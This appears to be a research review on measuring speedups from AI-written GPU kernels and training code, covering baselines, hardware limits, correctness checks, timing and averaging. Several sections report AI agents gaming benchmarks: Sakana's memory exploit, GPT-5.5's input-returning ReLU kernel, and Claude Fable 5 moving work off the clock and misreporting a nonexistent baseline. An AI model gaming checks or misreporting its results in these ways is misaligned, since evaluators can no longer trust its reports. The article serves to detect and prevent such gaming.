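Researchers have now used some of these stronger baselines to evaluate agents that test and revise their kernels. *LLM4LLM* (2026) reports the usual kind of result, an average Level 2 speedup over eager PyTorch of 2.63x on an H100 and 2.75x on an older A100. Poddar and colleagues timed their agent's kernels against both eager mode and torch.compile with max-autotune. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was much less capable than the strongest model available by then, and used about 1,100 GPU-hours for the 250 problems.

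| Level | Agent over eager | Agent over torch.compile | The same, with 17 lower-precision results set to 1x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.72x | 1.40x | 1.14x |
| 2 | 1.79x | 1.15x | 1.07x |
| 3 | 1.56x | 1.07x | 1.04x |

At Level 2, the compiler accounts for most of the 1.79x. Its own speedup over eager mode was 1.56x, which leaves a factor of 1.15. That remainder depends heavily on precision. In 16 of the 17 cases in the last column, the agent's code explicitly used a 16-bit format or allowed TF32, and in the other it left the choice to default settings. Counting these cases as 1x is a rough correction, because some of the kernels might still be faster at full precision. But nobody has timed them that way, so the 1.40x at Level 1 is best read as an upper estimate.

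The median speedup over torch.compile was 1.01x at Level 1 and 1.00x at the other two levels, and the agent beat the compiler by more than 3 percent on only 70 of the 250 problems. When the agent failed, Poddar and colleagues counted the result as 1x. That is reasonable for a tool that returns the original program when it can't do better, but it is another reason not to compare these figures with the 0.88x.

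Their results also show that timing a kernel on its own can mislead. On one Level 2 problem, the agent's logs show a 30.75x speedup for an isolated kernel, but the complete program containing it ran at 0.994x the speed of torch.compile. The agent may have timed the isolated kernel against an earlier version it had written itself, which would be easy to beat if it was a slow first draft.

Expert kernels are a harder test than either of PyTorch's modes. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *D2K-Bench*, collected 26 tasks for which specialists had already written fast kernels, many of them in widely used software for running language models. Agents had 350 turns per task on a B200 GPU. They could not see the experts' code, but in a second set of runs they received written explanations of the experts' designs. Li and colleagues report every result relative to an early submission by Claude Fable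 5. Dividing their averages by the PyTorch and expert scores gives two sets of speedups for the same kernels:

| Code | Speedup over PyTorch | Speedup over expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25x | 0.59x |
| Expert kernels | 42x | 1x |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48x | 1.15x |
| GPT-6 Astra, with design explanations | 59x | 1.43x |

Both models' kernels are far faster than PyTorch, but Claude Opus 4.8's are much slower than the experts' kernels, while GPT-6 Astra's are faster. The comparison with experts, in the right-hand column, is much more informative about whether AI can do an expert's work. It shows that the best model of late 2026 could beat strong human kernels without being told how they worked.

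The 15 percent margin needs some care because the agent knew exactly which configurations Li and colleagues would time, while the experts' kernels come from software that has to serve many models and input sizes. A specialist with the same knowledge might also have gained some speed. The speedups over PyTorch are so large because Li and colleagues picked operations that experts had improved by changing the algorithm or the movement of data, where a plain PyTorch program is least efficient.

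### The hardware limit

Any software baseline becomes out of date when somebody writes better software. The hardware offers a target that moves only with a new chip. A kernel has to do a certain amount of arithmetic and move a certain amount of data to and from the GPU's main memory, and the chip has a maximum rate for each. This gives a minimum time:

minimum time = the larger of (arithmetic operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second)

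The formula uses the larger of the two times, not their sum, because a GPU can calculate and move data at once. A kernel is compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer and memory-bound if the data transfer takes longer.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence works through a compute-bound case, the multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in BF16 on an H100. The multiplication needs 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion, which take 0.14 ms at the chip's peak rate of 990 trillion per second. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 100 million bytes, which takes 0.03 ms at 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The minimum runtime is the longer of the two times, 0.14 ms.

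ReLU is memory-bound. In the version of the problem that *KernelBench-Verified* used, the input has 4,096 × 393,216 numbers, or about 1.61 billion. Each number takes four bytes, so the kernel has to read 6.44 billion bytes and write as many, a total of 12.88 billion. The memory of an H200 moves 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so the kernel needs at least 2.68 ms. The arithmetic is only one comparison per number, which would take 0.16 ms even at 10 trillion comparisons per second, so it doesn't affect this minimum.

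This calculation is enough to expose a false speedup. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel for this problem with a reported speedup of 374x. Since the work takes at least 2.68 ms, a real speedup of that size would require the PyTorch baseline to take at least a second. But PyTorch takes about 7 ms for the enlarged ReLU problem even on an H100, which has slower memory. The kernel had returned its input unchanged, which gave the right answer only because the test inputs contained no negative numbers. Stanford Scaling Intelligence recommends comparing results with the hardware limit for this reason, and suggests looking more closely at any kernel that comes very near it.

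### NVIDIA's speed-of-light score

NVIDIA's kernel engineers call the hardware limit the "speed of light", or SOL, and measure their own work against it. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi et al., 2026) turned this practice into a benchmark. Its 235 problems come from 124 AI models and run on the B200 GPU. A tool called SOLAR reads each PyTorch reference program, counts the arithmetic and the data the program must move if all the operations are fused, and calculates the minimum time. The PyTorch program defines the correct output but doesn't have to be the baseline.

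The score for a kernel depends on three times: the baseline's (T_b), the new kernel's (T_k) and the hardware limit (T_SOL).

score = (T_b − T_SOL) ÷ [(T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)]

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that reaches the limit scores 1, and a very slow one scores close to 0. If a kernel closes a share g of the gap between the baseline and the limit, its score is 1 ÷ (2 − g), so closing half the gap gives 0.67. Lin and colleagues ran their own agent on all the problems and found a median score of 0.73 with PyTorch as the baseline, which corresponds to closing about 63 percent of the gap.

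Comparing a kernel with the hardware limit can reveal room for improvement that its speedup over PyTorch does not. Across the benchmark's workloads, Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the limit. Some kernels were ten times faster than PyTorch but still more than ten times slower than the hardware allowed, so a further large speedup may be possible on those problems.

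But the score still depends on the baseline, as the ReLU problem shows. Suppose a kernel takes 3 ms and two testers use baselines of 4 ms and 8 ms. The last row of the table keeps the 4 ms baseline but assumes programs can reach only 90 percent of the memory's advertised speed, which raises the limit from 2.68 to 2.98 ms.

| Baseline | Assumed limit | Speedup | SOL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 2.68 ms | 1.33x | 0.81 |
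| 8 ms | 2.68 ms | 2.67x | 0.94 |
| 4 ms | 2.98 ms | 1.33x | 0.98 |

The kernel is the same in every row, but a slower baseline raises its score from 0.81 to 0.94. This change is smaller than the doubling of the speedup, though still enough to reorder a leaderboard. With a very slow baseline, a kernel can score high even when it is far from the limit, just as a slow program could close most of the gap in Anthropic's hiring test. If the limit is 1 ms and the baseline takes 100 ms, a kernel that takes 10 ms scores 0.92.

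Lin and colleagues reduce the problem by using the best valid programs their agent found as baselines. They keep these programs private and may replace them as better ones appear. A program that scored 0.73 against PyTorch scores 0.5 once it becomes the baseline. Scores from different releases of the benchmark are therefore not comparable, and anyone tracking progress over time should record the running times in milliseconds, which the test program also reports.

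The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on how the hardware is modeled. At 0.81 the kernel seems to have room for improvement, while at 0.98 the same kernel is almost finished. Peak rates are hard to sustain, partly because a GPU slows down when it gets too hot or draws too much power. SOLAR can allow for the limited size of the chip's fast memory, but Lin and colleagues warn that real hardware may not be able to reach the limits it calculates.

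The calculated limit can also be too slow. SOLAR uses the shapes of the inputs but not their values, so for the diagonal matrix it would count the multiplications by zero as necessary work. More generally, it calculates the limit for the operations in the PyTorch program, and a better algorithm may need fewer.

Li and colleagues encountered this with a step of the Muon optimizer that repeatedly updates a large rectangular matrix. The PyTorch version performs ten multiplications with the full rectangular matrix, two in each of five rounds. The expert version does most of its computation on smaller square matrices and needs only four multiplications with the full matrix. Kernels that used such a method finished in less than the calculated minimum time.

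The score stops making sense when a kernel runs faster than the calculated limit. Suppose the limit is 10 ms and the baseline takes 12 ms. A kernel that takes 9 ms scores 2 ÷ (−1 + 2), which is 2. A faster kernel that takes 7 ms scores 2 ÷ (−3 + 2), which is −2. Li and colleagues saw negative scores for three of the strongest models and decided not to report the measure. Lin and colleagues treat any time below the limit as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the calculation, since the time alone doesn't show whether the kernel used a better algorithm or skipped the work.

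## How to check that faster code does the same work

A short running time means nothing if the new code no longer does the job. The usual check for a GPU kernel, which compares its outputs with the original program's on random inputs, has to allow for small differences. A computer rounds after each addition, so a kernel that adds the same numbers in a different order gets a slightly different sum. KernelBench therefore accepts a number in the output if

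|new − original| ≤ t + t × |original|

where t is a small tolerance, by default 0.0001 for FP32 and 0.01 for 16-bit formats. With a tolerance of 0.01, a kernel that should return 5 can return anything from 4.94 to 5.06.

A wrong kernel can pass this check if the test inputs are too similar or the tolerance is too loose for the size of the outputs.

### Narrow inputs

GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel with the false 374x speedup returned any matrix of the test's shape unchanged, which is correct only if the matrix has no negative numbers. The standard prompt includes the code that generates the test inputs, so GPT-5.5 could see both their shape and their range (0 to 1). For matrices of any other shape, the program ran a correct ReLU kernel, so varying only the shape of the test inputs would not have revealed the problem.

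*KernelBench-Verified* keeps the shape and changes the values. It runs each kernel on four versions of the inputs, three of which the model has never seen:

| Inputs | Faults they can expose |
|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary mistakes |
| Multiplied by 3 | Numbers that grow too large, rounding errors that build up |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Division by values near zero, small numbers that vanish |
| Multiplied by −1 | Shortcuts that work only for positive numbers |

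A kernel has to pass on all four, but the researchers time it only on the original inputs, which keeps the timings comparable with earlier KernelBench results.

GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup at Level 1 fell from 1.37x to 1.17x under these tests. The ReLU kernel alone could explain more than a third of that drop, because one result of 374x among 100 problems raises the geometric mean by about 6 percent. Across all seven models, at least one kernel produced wrong results on the new inputs for 26 of the 100 Level 1 problems, compared with 7 of the 100 at Level 2 and 2 of the 50 at Level 3. The negated inputs revealed the most failures.

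Some of the failures were honest mistakes. One Level 2 kernel by GPT-5.5 calculated a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The formula is mathematically correct and needs only one pass over the data, but when the two quantities are nearly equal, subtracting them leaves mostly rounding error. The kernel's largest error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs, 0.236 on the tripled ones and 0.089 on the shrunken ones. Someone with data on a different scale would have got wrong answers without any warning.

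Rescaling the inputs doesn't expose every fault. Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel for a loss function, with a reported speedup of 8.3x, that paired predictions with the wrong targets. The problem's output is a single average over about a billion terms. With random data, the wrong pairing gives almost the same average as the right one, and all four versions of the inputs are equally random. The fault would probably have shown up in a test where the targets followed a pattern, such as all the positive ones coming first, and the predictions matched them.

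### Outputs smaller than the tolerance

If every correct output is smaller than the tolerance, a kernel can pass by returning zeros. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that this works on 4 of the first 60 Level 1 problems in 16-bit arithmetic, and on 2 in FP32. One is softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive fractions that sum to 1. Each row here has 393,216 numbers, so the average fraction is roughly 0.0000025, about 4,000 times smaller than the 16-bit tolerance.

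Two kernels in the team's own results had benefited from this. One applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row summed to 384, the number of blocks in a row, instead of 1. Its 1.741x speedup was the team's best result for two days. The other kernel scored a 283x speedup but wrote only 0.3 percent of its output.

Agarwal and colleagues investigated the second kernel only because its speedup was physically impossible. On their A100 GPUs, memory speed alone makes a correct softmax of this size take more than 4 ms, so for the speedup to be real, the baseline would have had to take over a second. KernelBench's automatic cheating detector had missed both kernels because it detects calls to ready-made libraries, and neither kernel made any.

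The replacement checks start with an error measure that doesn't depend on the size of the outputs:

relative error = ‖new − original‖ ÷ ‖original‖

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Agarwal and colleagues limit the relative error to 0.02. An output of zeros has a relative error of 1, however small the correct numbers are. The blockwise softmax returned numbers about 384 times the correct values, so its relative error was about 383. A second limit holds the largest single error to 5 percent of the largest correct value, because a few bad numbers can barely change a total over millions.

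They also measure how much of the output the kernel filled in and compare this with the share of nonzero numbers in the correct output, since some correct outputs contain many zeros. One of their genuinely fast kernels multiplies triangular matrices and writes only 50.01 percent of its output, because the rest should be zero.

The remaining check uses known properties of the operation. Softmax rows must sum to 1, and the two faulty kernels had row sums of 384 and 0.0026. It is safer to use all of the checks, because measuring the share of output written would miss the blockwise kernel, which filled in every row completely. Agarwal and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that any one of the checks catches both kernels.

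Lowering the tolerance can raise an agent's average speedup by rejecting kernels that are correct but slow. When *KernelBench-Verified* lowered it from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of Level 1 problems that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99 to 83 percent, but its average speedup rose from 0.90x to 1.25x. The stricter limit rejected kernels that add up very many numbers, where ordinary rounding can produce errors of around 0.0001. Those kernels also tended to be slow, so rejecting them raised the average, which covers only kernels that pass.

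### Checks that reject correct kernels

A faulty check can also hide real speedups. Agarwal and colleagues at first rejected three correct convolution kernels because their outputs were off by about 140 percent. Convolution layers start with random weights, and the test program had not reset the random number generator before building each version, so the original and new kernels used different weights. The size of the error was a clue, since two unrelated outputs of equal magnitude typically differ by √2 times that magnitude, or about 141 percent.

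Another fault made correct convolutions look wrong by a factor of 10¹¹. The relative error was calculated by dividing by the correct value, with a floor of 10⁻¹² on the divisor, which was far too low to stop harmless rounding errors from becoming enormous when the correct value was close to zero. The three convolution speedups appeared only after the team had fixed both faults. They were among the 22 speedups that the team eventually confirmed for GPT-5.6 on 56 problems.

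Agarwal and colleagues counted ten measurement errors in 19 experiments, and each error had led them to a confident but wrong conclusion. They found four of the ten by running the whole test on a handwritten kernel they knew to be correct, because if such a kernel fails, the problem must be in the test.

### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that translates PyTorch programs into GPU kernels and improves them over many rounds. The company said its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The typical speedup was much smaller. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 problems, with a median speedup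 of 1.52x on those 186 and 1.34x on all 250. Speedups of 50x or more came from a few operations.

Outsiders who tried to verify the speedups could not, and within days Sakana published a correction saying that the agent had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases. The agent had also found exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologized, said it had closed many of the loopholes, and promised to revise the paper.

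The correction doesn't describe the memory exploit in detail, but Stanford Scaling Intelligence lists a common kind, in which the new kernel does nothing and the test program reads its output from memory where the original program has just left the right answer. A tester can prevent this by running the new kernel first or by overwriting the memory with meaningless values before each run.

Exploits that come from flaws in the tasks are easier to trace. The highest Level 2 speedup in the original paper's highlights was 112x, on a problem that ends with group normalization followed by a mean. Group normalization shifts the numbers in each group so that they average zero. Their mean is therefore always zero, and a kernel can return zeros without doing any work. *KernelBench-Verified* found three Level 2 problems of this kind, on which GPT-5.5 scored 71x, 34x and 235x, and left them out of its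 results. Hidden inputs can't expose such a kernel, because zero is the right answer for all of them. The second-highest speedup in Sakana's highlights, 84x, has a similar explanation, because that problem applies softmax to one number at a time, which always gives 1.

Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said that the system had "cheated" and that preliminary corrected results were closer to a gain of 10 to 100 percent, or 1.1x to 2x, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarizes a Nikkei Asia report. The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), appeared that September. The researchers ran a newer version of the agent on the 200 problems at Levels 1 and 2. Its average speedup was 3.13x on all 200 and 1.49x after they removed the defective problems.

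Part of the gap between 3.13x and 1.49x is real speedup over weak baselines rather than cheating. The researchers removed problems whose outputs were tiny or hardly changed with the inputs, but also problems whose PyTorch program a language model had judged wasteful. Together these filters removed nearly 90 of the 200 problems, about 60 of them only because the program was judged wasteful. One of the paper's two examples of a "cheating" kernel, with a speedup of 51x, correctly solves the diagonal matrix problem, where the baseline does unnecessary work.

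Stanford Scaling Intelligence has since repaired many of these problems in KernelBench v0.1, for example by reordering steps that canceled each other out. It replaced a problem only if no repair was possible.

### When the output is a trained model

Testers can check training code by whether the trained model reaches a target loss or accuracy. They can't compare outputs number by number, because two good training runs produce models with different weights. Using a target also leaves the agent free to change the training method, which is the source of many real improvements. But accuracy varies by chance from run to run, so a program that reaches the target once may miss it the next time. The tester also has to decide which parts of the program to time.

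Both problems came up in a 2026 test on the CIFAR-10 speedrun. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and the goal of the speedrun is to train a model to classify them with 94 percent accuracy in the shortest time on one A100 GPU. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each got five runs, with 100 million tokens per run. They started from the record program, which takes 1.98 seconds.

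According to the scores recorded during the runs, Fable had cut the training time by 22 percent. The researchers then checked its changes by hand, restored the work that Fable had moved outside the timed section, and ran the best program 200 times. The corrected time was 1.828 seconds, a cut of 7.6 percent, or a speedup of 1.08x.

That was still a new record, due mostly to a method called progressive resizing. Fable's program trains on images shrunk to 24 × 24 pixels, moves to 28 × 28 after a few passes through the data, and finishes at the full 32 × 32. Small images contain less information, so the training needs slightly more passes, but the early steps take much less compute. Contestants in other image-recognition speedruns had already used the method, though nobody had published it for this one.

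Fable's other savings came from what the clock covered and where the program ran:

| What the tester accepts | Time | Speedup over 1.98 s |
|---|---|---|
| Real changes only | 1.828 s | 1.08x |
| Data preparation moved off the clock | 1.766 s | 1.12x |
| The same, on selected faster machines | 1.726 s | 1.15x |

At 1.726 seconds, about 40 percent of the apparent saving would have been false. The submitted program also paused for 60 seconds before each timed run to let the GPU cool, which saved about 9 ms.

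Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve the record program, so the researchers gave them an older, slower one. The researchers had lengthened its training to 10.5 passes through the data because it sometimes missed the 94 percent target with less training, and the models wasted time trying to fix that. In every run, both models shortened the training to between 9 and 9.75 passes. That change alone would save roughly 7 to 14 percent, out of a total improvement of about 23 percent. An agent can gain speed by removing a safety margin from the starting code, so a tester who adds one should subtract that gain from the result.

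Fable's own notes were only partly useful for the regrading. In them, Fable called algorithm and kernel changes "genuine" and never used that word for the pauses or the search for faster machines. But it presented the early data preparation as an ordinary technique. Fable often turned to the pauses and the machine search after it had declared the work finished and received an automatic message to keep improving. In another run, it took credit in its final report for parts of the record program and cited a 12-second baseline that didn't exist. A line-by-line comparison of the final code with the starting code is a better way to see what an agent changed.

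### Specialization or exploitation

Preparing the data before timing starts is fair in some settings. A researcher who trains hundreds of models on the same images might well prepare them once and reuse them. It was unfair here because the record program's time included this preparation, and both times in a speedup have to cover the same work.

Kernel testers disagree about whether a kernel may be built for one input shape. *KernelBench-Verified* defends the practice. One of GPT-5.5's kernels has a loop that always runs over 64 channels, the number in the problem. Because this number is fixed before compilation, the compiler can write out all 64 steps and keep the intermediate values in the chip's fastest memory. The kernel reached a 2.2x speedup. It would give wrong answers with more than 64 channels, but human engineers routinely write kernels like this, so a test with other shapes would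 penalize a normal optimization. The same argument doesn't justify a kernel that returns a ReLU input unchanged because the test values happen to be positive, since negative values are also valid inputs.

Lange and colleagues argue instead that real software has to handle many shapes, and that kernels tuned for one shape look impressive in a test but are often impractical. Their replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, checks each kernel for correctness with several shapes and starting weights. When they timed their own agent's kernels on new shapes, two fairly simple kernels lost speed, while one for a block of an image-recognition network kept its advantage.

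Whether a specialized kernel is acceptable depends on who will use it. A company that serves one model to millions of people knows its channel count and can use a kernel built for it, but the maintainer of a general library can't rely on a single channel count. The task should therefore state which inputs the kernel must handle, and the tester should sample from all of them. A kernel can be specialized as long as it works on every permitted input. If it works only on the inputs the tester chose, its speedup is false, even if the model didn't plan this.

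This rule still leaves hard cases. *KernelBench-Verified* classifies a GPT-5.5 kernel for cumulative products, in which each output is the product of all the inputs so far, as an exploit. The kernel fills the output with zeros and stops multiplying once the product is too small for the computer to represent. With inputs between 0 and 1, that happens within about the first 150 of the 32,768 numbers in a row. The kernel's answers are still right, because a product that is exactly zero stays zero for any finite inputs. But the 4.3x speedup doesn't carry over to a row of larger numbers, which would need all the multiplications. This looks like a timing problem more than a correctness problem, and the remedy is to time the kernel on realistic data.

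The kernels that return a constant zero are similar. Spotting that a calculation cancels out is good engineering, and a user who really had such a program would be glad to know. But the tester can make the speedup as large as they like by adding pointless work before the cancellation, so it is almost no evidence of skill at writing kernels.

Testers can also withhold the information that makes exploits possible. *KernelBench-Verified* found exploits that had survived its tests on four problems. When it removed the input generator and exact sizes from those prompts and asked for new kernels, the exploits disappeared. But models also need exact sizes to specialize kernels legitimately, so hiding the sizes in every prompt would make those kernels slower. Giving the model the input shapes but not the values would be a reasonable compromise for most tasks.

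### A checking procedure

The cheapest checks should come first, because they can save hours of work on the others.

1. Compare the running time with the hardware limit. This exposes the 283x softmax and the 374x ReLU in a minute. It would not have caught the 1.741x softmax, so a plausible time is only a reason to continue.

2. Run the kernel on inputs the agent has not seen. Keep the shape and change the sign, the scale and the pattern of the values, then try any other shapes that the task permits. Don't tell the agent which hidden test it failed, since it could adjust its code to that test without fixing the fault. For training code, the equivalent is to repeat the run many times with new random seeds and require the average to reach the target.

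3. Measure the error relative to the size of the correct output, and check how much of the output the kernel wrote. Add a known property, such as row sums, where the operation has one.

4. Test the test. Send a known-good kernel through the whole process, and then one that returns only zeros. If the zeros pass, the problem can't tell working kernels from empty ones. This is an easy mistake to make. In the first draft of a benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues built themselves, the largest output in one problem was only 1.25 times the tolerance.

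5. Read the code of every surprisingly fast result, and compare it with the starting code. For training tasks, list everything that runs before the clock starts.

Language models can help reviewers decide which kernels to read. *KernelBench-Verified* gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after the stricter tests. Both models flagged the same six, of which the researchers judged four to be exploits and two to be legitimate specialization. The true number of exploits is probably higher, because Claude alone flagged another eight kernels that, according to the paper, contain incorrect algebra whose results happened to fall within the tolerance. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, mostly over special cases such as invalid numbers in the input. A person checking every kernel flagged by either model would have read 48 instead of 453.

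## Timing, repetition and averaging

Timing errors can produce a wrong speedup figure even when the kernel is correct. The method used to average results across tasks can also change which model ranks highest.

### Timing one kernel

A program on the CPU starts a GPU kernel by putting it in a queue, then continues without waiting for it to finish. If the program reads the clock immediately, it measures only the time needed to queue the work, and a slow kernel looks almost instant. Benchmarks usually avoid this by having the GPU record the start and end times, or by waiting for the kernel to finish before reading the clock.

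Waiting for the GPU to finish adds a timing error. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026), a comparison of three GPU programming languages, describes a delay of about 130 microseconds while the CPU program wakes up again. This delay made some runs of one version seem to take four times as long as usual, although the kernel's own time was steady. Timing several launches together and dividing the total by the number of launches removed the problem.

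The first runs of a kernel are usually slow because the GPU is still loading code and setting up memory. Testers therefore discard some warm-up runs, three in KernelBench's case. For a kernel that takes 0.013 ms, though, three runs last only 0.04 ms. *KernelFoundry* (2026) instead requires at least one second of warm-up and one second of measurement.

Some warm-up effects last much longer. *From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026) timed matrix multiplications in order of size. Over 1,024 measurements, the time to read one of the matrices drifted by 43 percent as the GPU got faster at looking up memory addresses. Sizes tested later therefore looked better than they were. Testing the sizes in random order prevents this bias.

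Repeated runs can also be too fast, because the previous run may have left part of the kernel's data in the GPU's cache, a small on-chip memory much faster than main memory. Many testers clear the cache before each run. NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench does this by overwriting 256 MB of memory. Clearing the cache can make the test too strict, since in a real model the previous operation has often just written the kernel's input, which may still be in the cache. Either choice is reasonable if the baseline is timed the same way.

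The hardest thing to control is the GPU's clock speed, which changes with temperature and power use. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) puts the typical variation at 5 to 15 percent between measurements taken minutes or hours apart. *What Irregularity Costs* reports a much larger change, from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz within one session. Timing the old program at the start of that session and the new one at the end could have shown a 1.8x speedup even if the programs were identical and limited by arithmetic. Alternating between the programs spreads the drift over both.

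A tester can also lock the clock, but the locked speed affects the results. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Compute, locks the clock by default, and on one GPU it set it to about half the normal maximum. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) found that this made kernels 1.82 to 1.84 times slower than in production. A lower clock slows arithmetic more than main memory, so it can slow the two programs being compared by different amounts and change the measured speedup. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* instead runs matrix multiplications for about 1.5 seconds, notes the clock speed the GPU can sustain, and locks the clock at that speed.

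Timing errors can also hide real speedups. Agarwal and colleagues wrote their own timing loop, which left the GPU idle between runs. Its clock speed dropped as a result, and they retracted a speedup that was real.

### The fastest of many noisy runs

Suppose a program takes 100 ms and an agent writes several new versions that are all exactly as fast. The tester measures each version once, with a random error whose standard deviation is 3 ms, and keeps the fastest. The more versions the agent writes, the luckier the winner is likely to be:

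| Versions tried | Expected time of the winner | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.9 ms | 1.03x |
| 16 | 94.7 ms | 1.06x |
| 300 | 91.4 ms | 1.09x |

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the expected lead as 1.03 standard deviations for 4 versions and 1.77 for 16. For 300 versions, it is about 2.9. An apparent speedup of 1.09x would be larger than any single contribution to the NanoGPT speedrun since January 2025.

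Averaging 100 runs of each version reduces error that varies from run to run, but it doesn't remove error that lasts for the whole session, such as when a cool GPU runs at a high clock speed.

The problem remains when some versions really are faster. Suppose the true times of the 16 versions also vary around 100 ms, with a standard deviation of 3 ms. In Hu and Tang's model, only half of the winner's measured lead is real. The winner appears to take 92.5 ms, a speedup of 1.08x, but its true time is on average about 96.2 ms, a speedup of 1.04x.

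Hu and Tang tested this effect on language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the version with the best test score. With only 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They measured accuracy rather than running time, but the selection works the same way for both.

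To remove this selection bias, the tester can choose the winner first and then time both it and the original program in new runs. Errors in the new timings are as likely to make the winner look slower as faster, so the bias disappears on average. Agarwal and colleagues withdrew three claimed speedups after such a check, and METR's re-timing of the speedrun programs had a similar result. But the bias returns if the tester re-times ten finalists and reports the fastest.

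A lucky measurement can also mislead the agent during its search. If the agent has recorded 94.7 ms for a program that really takes 100 ms, it may reject a new version that takes 97 ms. Hu and Tang call this possible effect "lock-in", though their experiments don't settle how much real progress it prevents. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) gives agents a useful question for this situation: is the gain larger than the noise measured now, on this GPU?

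An agent might produce a faster or slower program the next time it runs, so measured speedups can vary with the run as well as with the timing. *KernelShift* (2026), a benchmark of kernels for ordinary processors, measured both kinds of variation. Timing the same kernels on new machines changed their speedups by a median of about 1 percent, while running the agents again changed the geometric mean over all tasks by 3 to 5 percent. On one of the four task sets, 8 of the 13 other systems were statistically indistinguishable from the best. A tester with a limited budget would therefore learn more from running the agent a second time than from repeatedly timing its first kernel.

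### Many tasks in one number

Imagine a benchmark of 100 tasks on which a model has a speedup of 1x on 99 and 374x on the other, the false result from GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel. Common summaries give very different impressions:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.73x |
| Geometric mean | 1.06x |
| Harmonic mean | 1.01x |
| Median | 1x |
| Share of tasks faster than the baseline | 1% |

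The arithmetic mean is misleading even without such an outlier. Suppose a new program is twice as fast as the old one on one task and half as fast on another, so its speedups are 2x and 0.5x. The arithmetic mean is 1.25x. If we use the new program as the baseline instead, the speedups are 0.5x and 2x, and the mean is again 1.25x, so each program appears to be faster than the other. The geometric mean is 1x with either baseline.

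The geometric mean treats equal percentage changes as equally important in every task. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) recommends it when relative changes matter most, which suits a benchmark whose tasks have no natural weights. But someone who wants to finish a particular set of jobs sooner cares about total time. If one job falls from 100 seconds to 50 and another rises from 1 second to 2, the geometric mean speedup is 1x, but the total falls from 101 seconds to 52, a speedup of 1.94x.

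If every task takes equally long with the baseline, the harmonic mean of the speedups equals the ratio of total times. In the table it is 1.01x because cutting one of 100 equally long tasks to almost no time saves only about 1 percent of the total.

The choice of summary statistic can decide which model ranks first. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test on whole programs, Hy4-Preview had the highest geometric mean speedup, at 2.13x, but GPT-6 Astra had the highest main score. That score ranks models in the same order as a harmonic mean that counts slower or incorrect programs as 1x.

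The median ignores how large the best and worst results are, so a false speedup of 374x has little effect on it, but it can also hide real gains. *Compiler-Grounded Hierarchical Diagnosis for LLM-Based Triton Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports 37 results with a median speedup of 2.73x and a geometric mean of 4.35x. Thirteen of the speedups were above 5x, and the median would be the same if all thirteen were ten times larger.

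KernelBench introduced another measure, fast_p, to combine correctness and speed:

fast_p = number of tasks with a correct kernel more than p times faster than the baseline ÷ number of all tasks

The score is the share of tasks on which the model's solution is correct and more than p times as fast as the baseline. With p = 0 it is the share of tasks solved correctly, and with p = 1 it is the share on which the model beat the baseline. A failed task lowers the score, and a single huge speedup can't dominate it.

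The fast_1 metric gives the same credit for a 1.001x speedup as for 100x, so timing noise can decide whether a kernel near 1x counts. It also gives no credit to a correct kernel that is slower than the baseline, just as it gives none to a wrong one. On Level 1 of *KernelBench-Verified*, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 both scored 34 percent on fast_1, though Opus solved 75 percent of the tasks with an average speedup of 0.53x and Kimi solved 96 percent with an average of 0.32x.

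*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) plots fast_p for every value of p. The plot is more informative than any single threshold because it shows how many kernels are slightly faster and how many are much faster. But the area between two models' curves equals the difference between their arithmetic means, so it is as sensitive to outliers as the means are.

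### Failed tasks and extra attempts

A failed task has no speedup, so many researchers average over the solved tasks alone. This can reward a model for solving only the easy ones. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 operations from vLLM, software for running language models. In a single attempt, the model Qwen3.5-27b solved one operation, with a speedup of 2.05x. The coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, solved 34, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.02x. Ranking by speedup alone would put Qwen3.5-27b far ahead despite its 49 failures. Zang and colleagues warn against ranking models by these averages.

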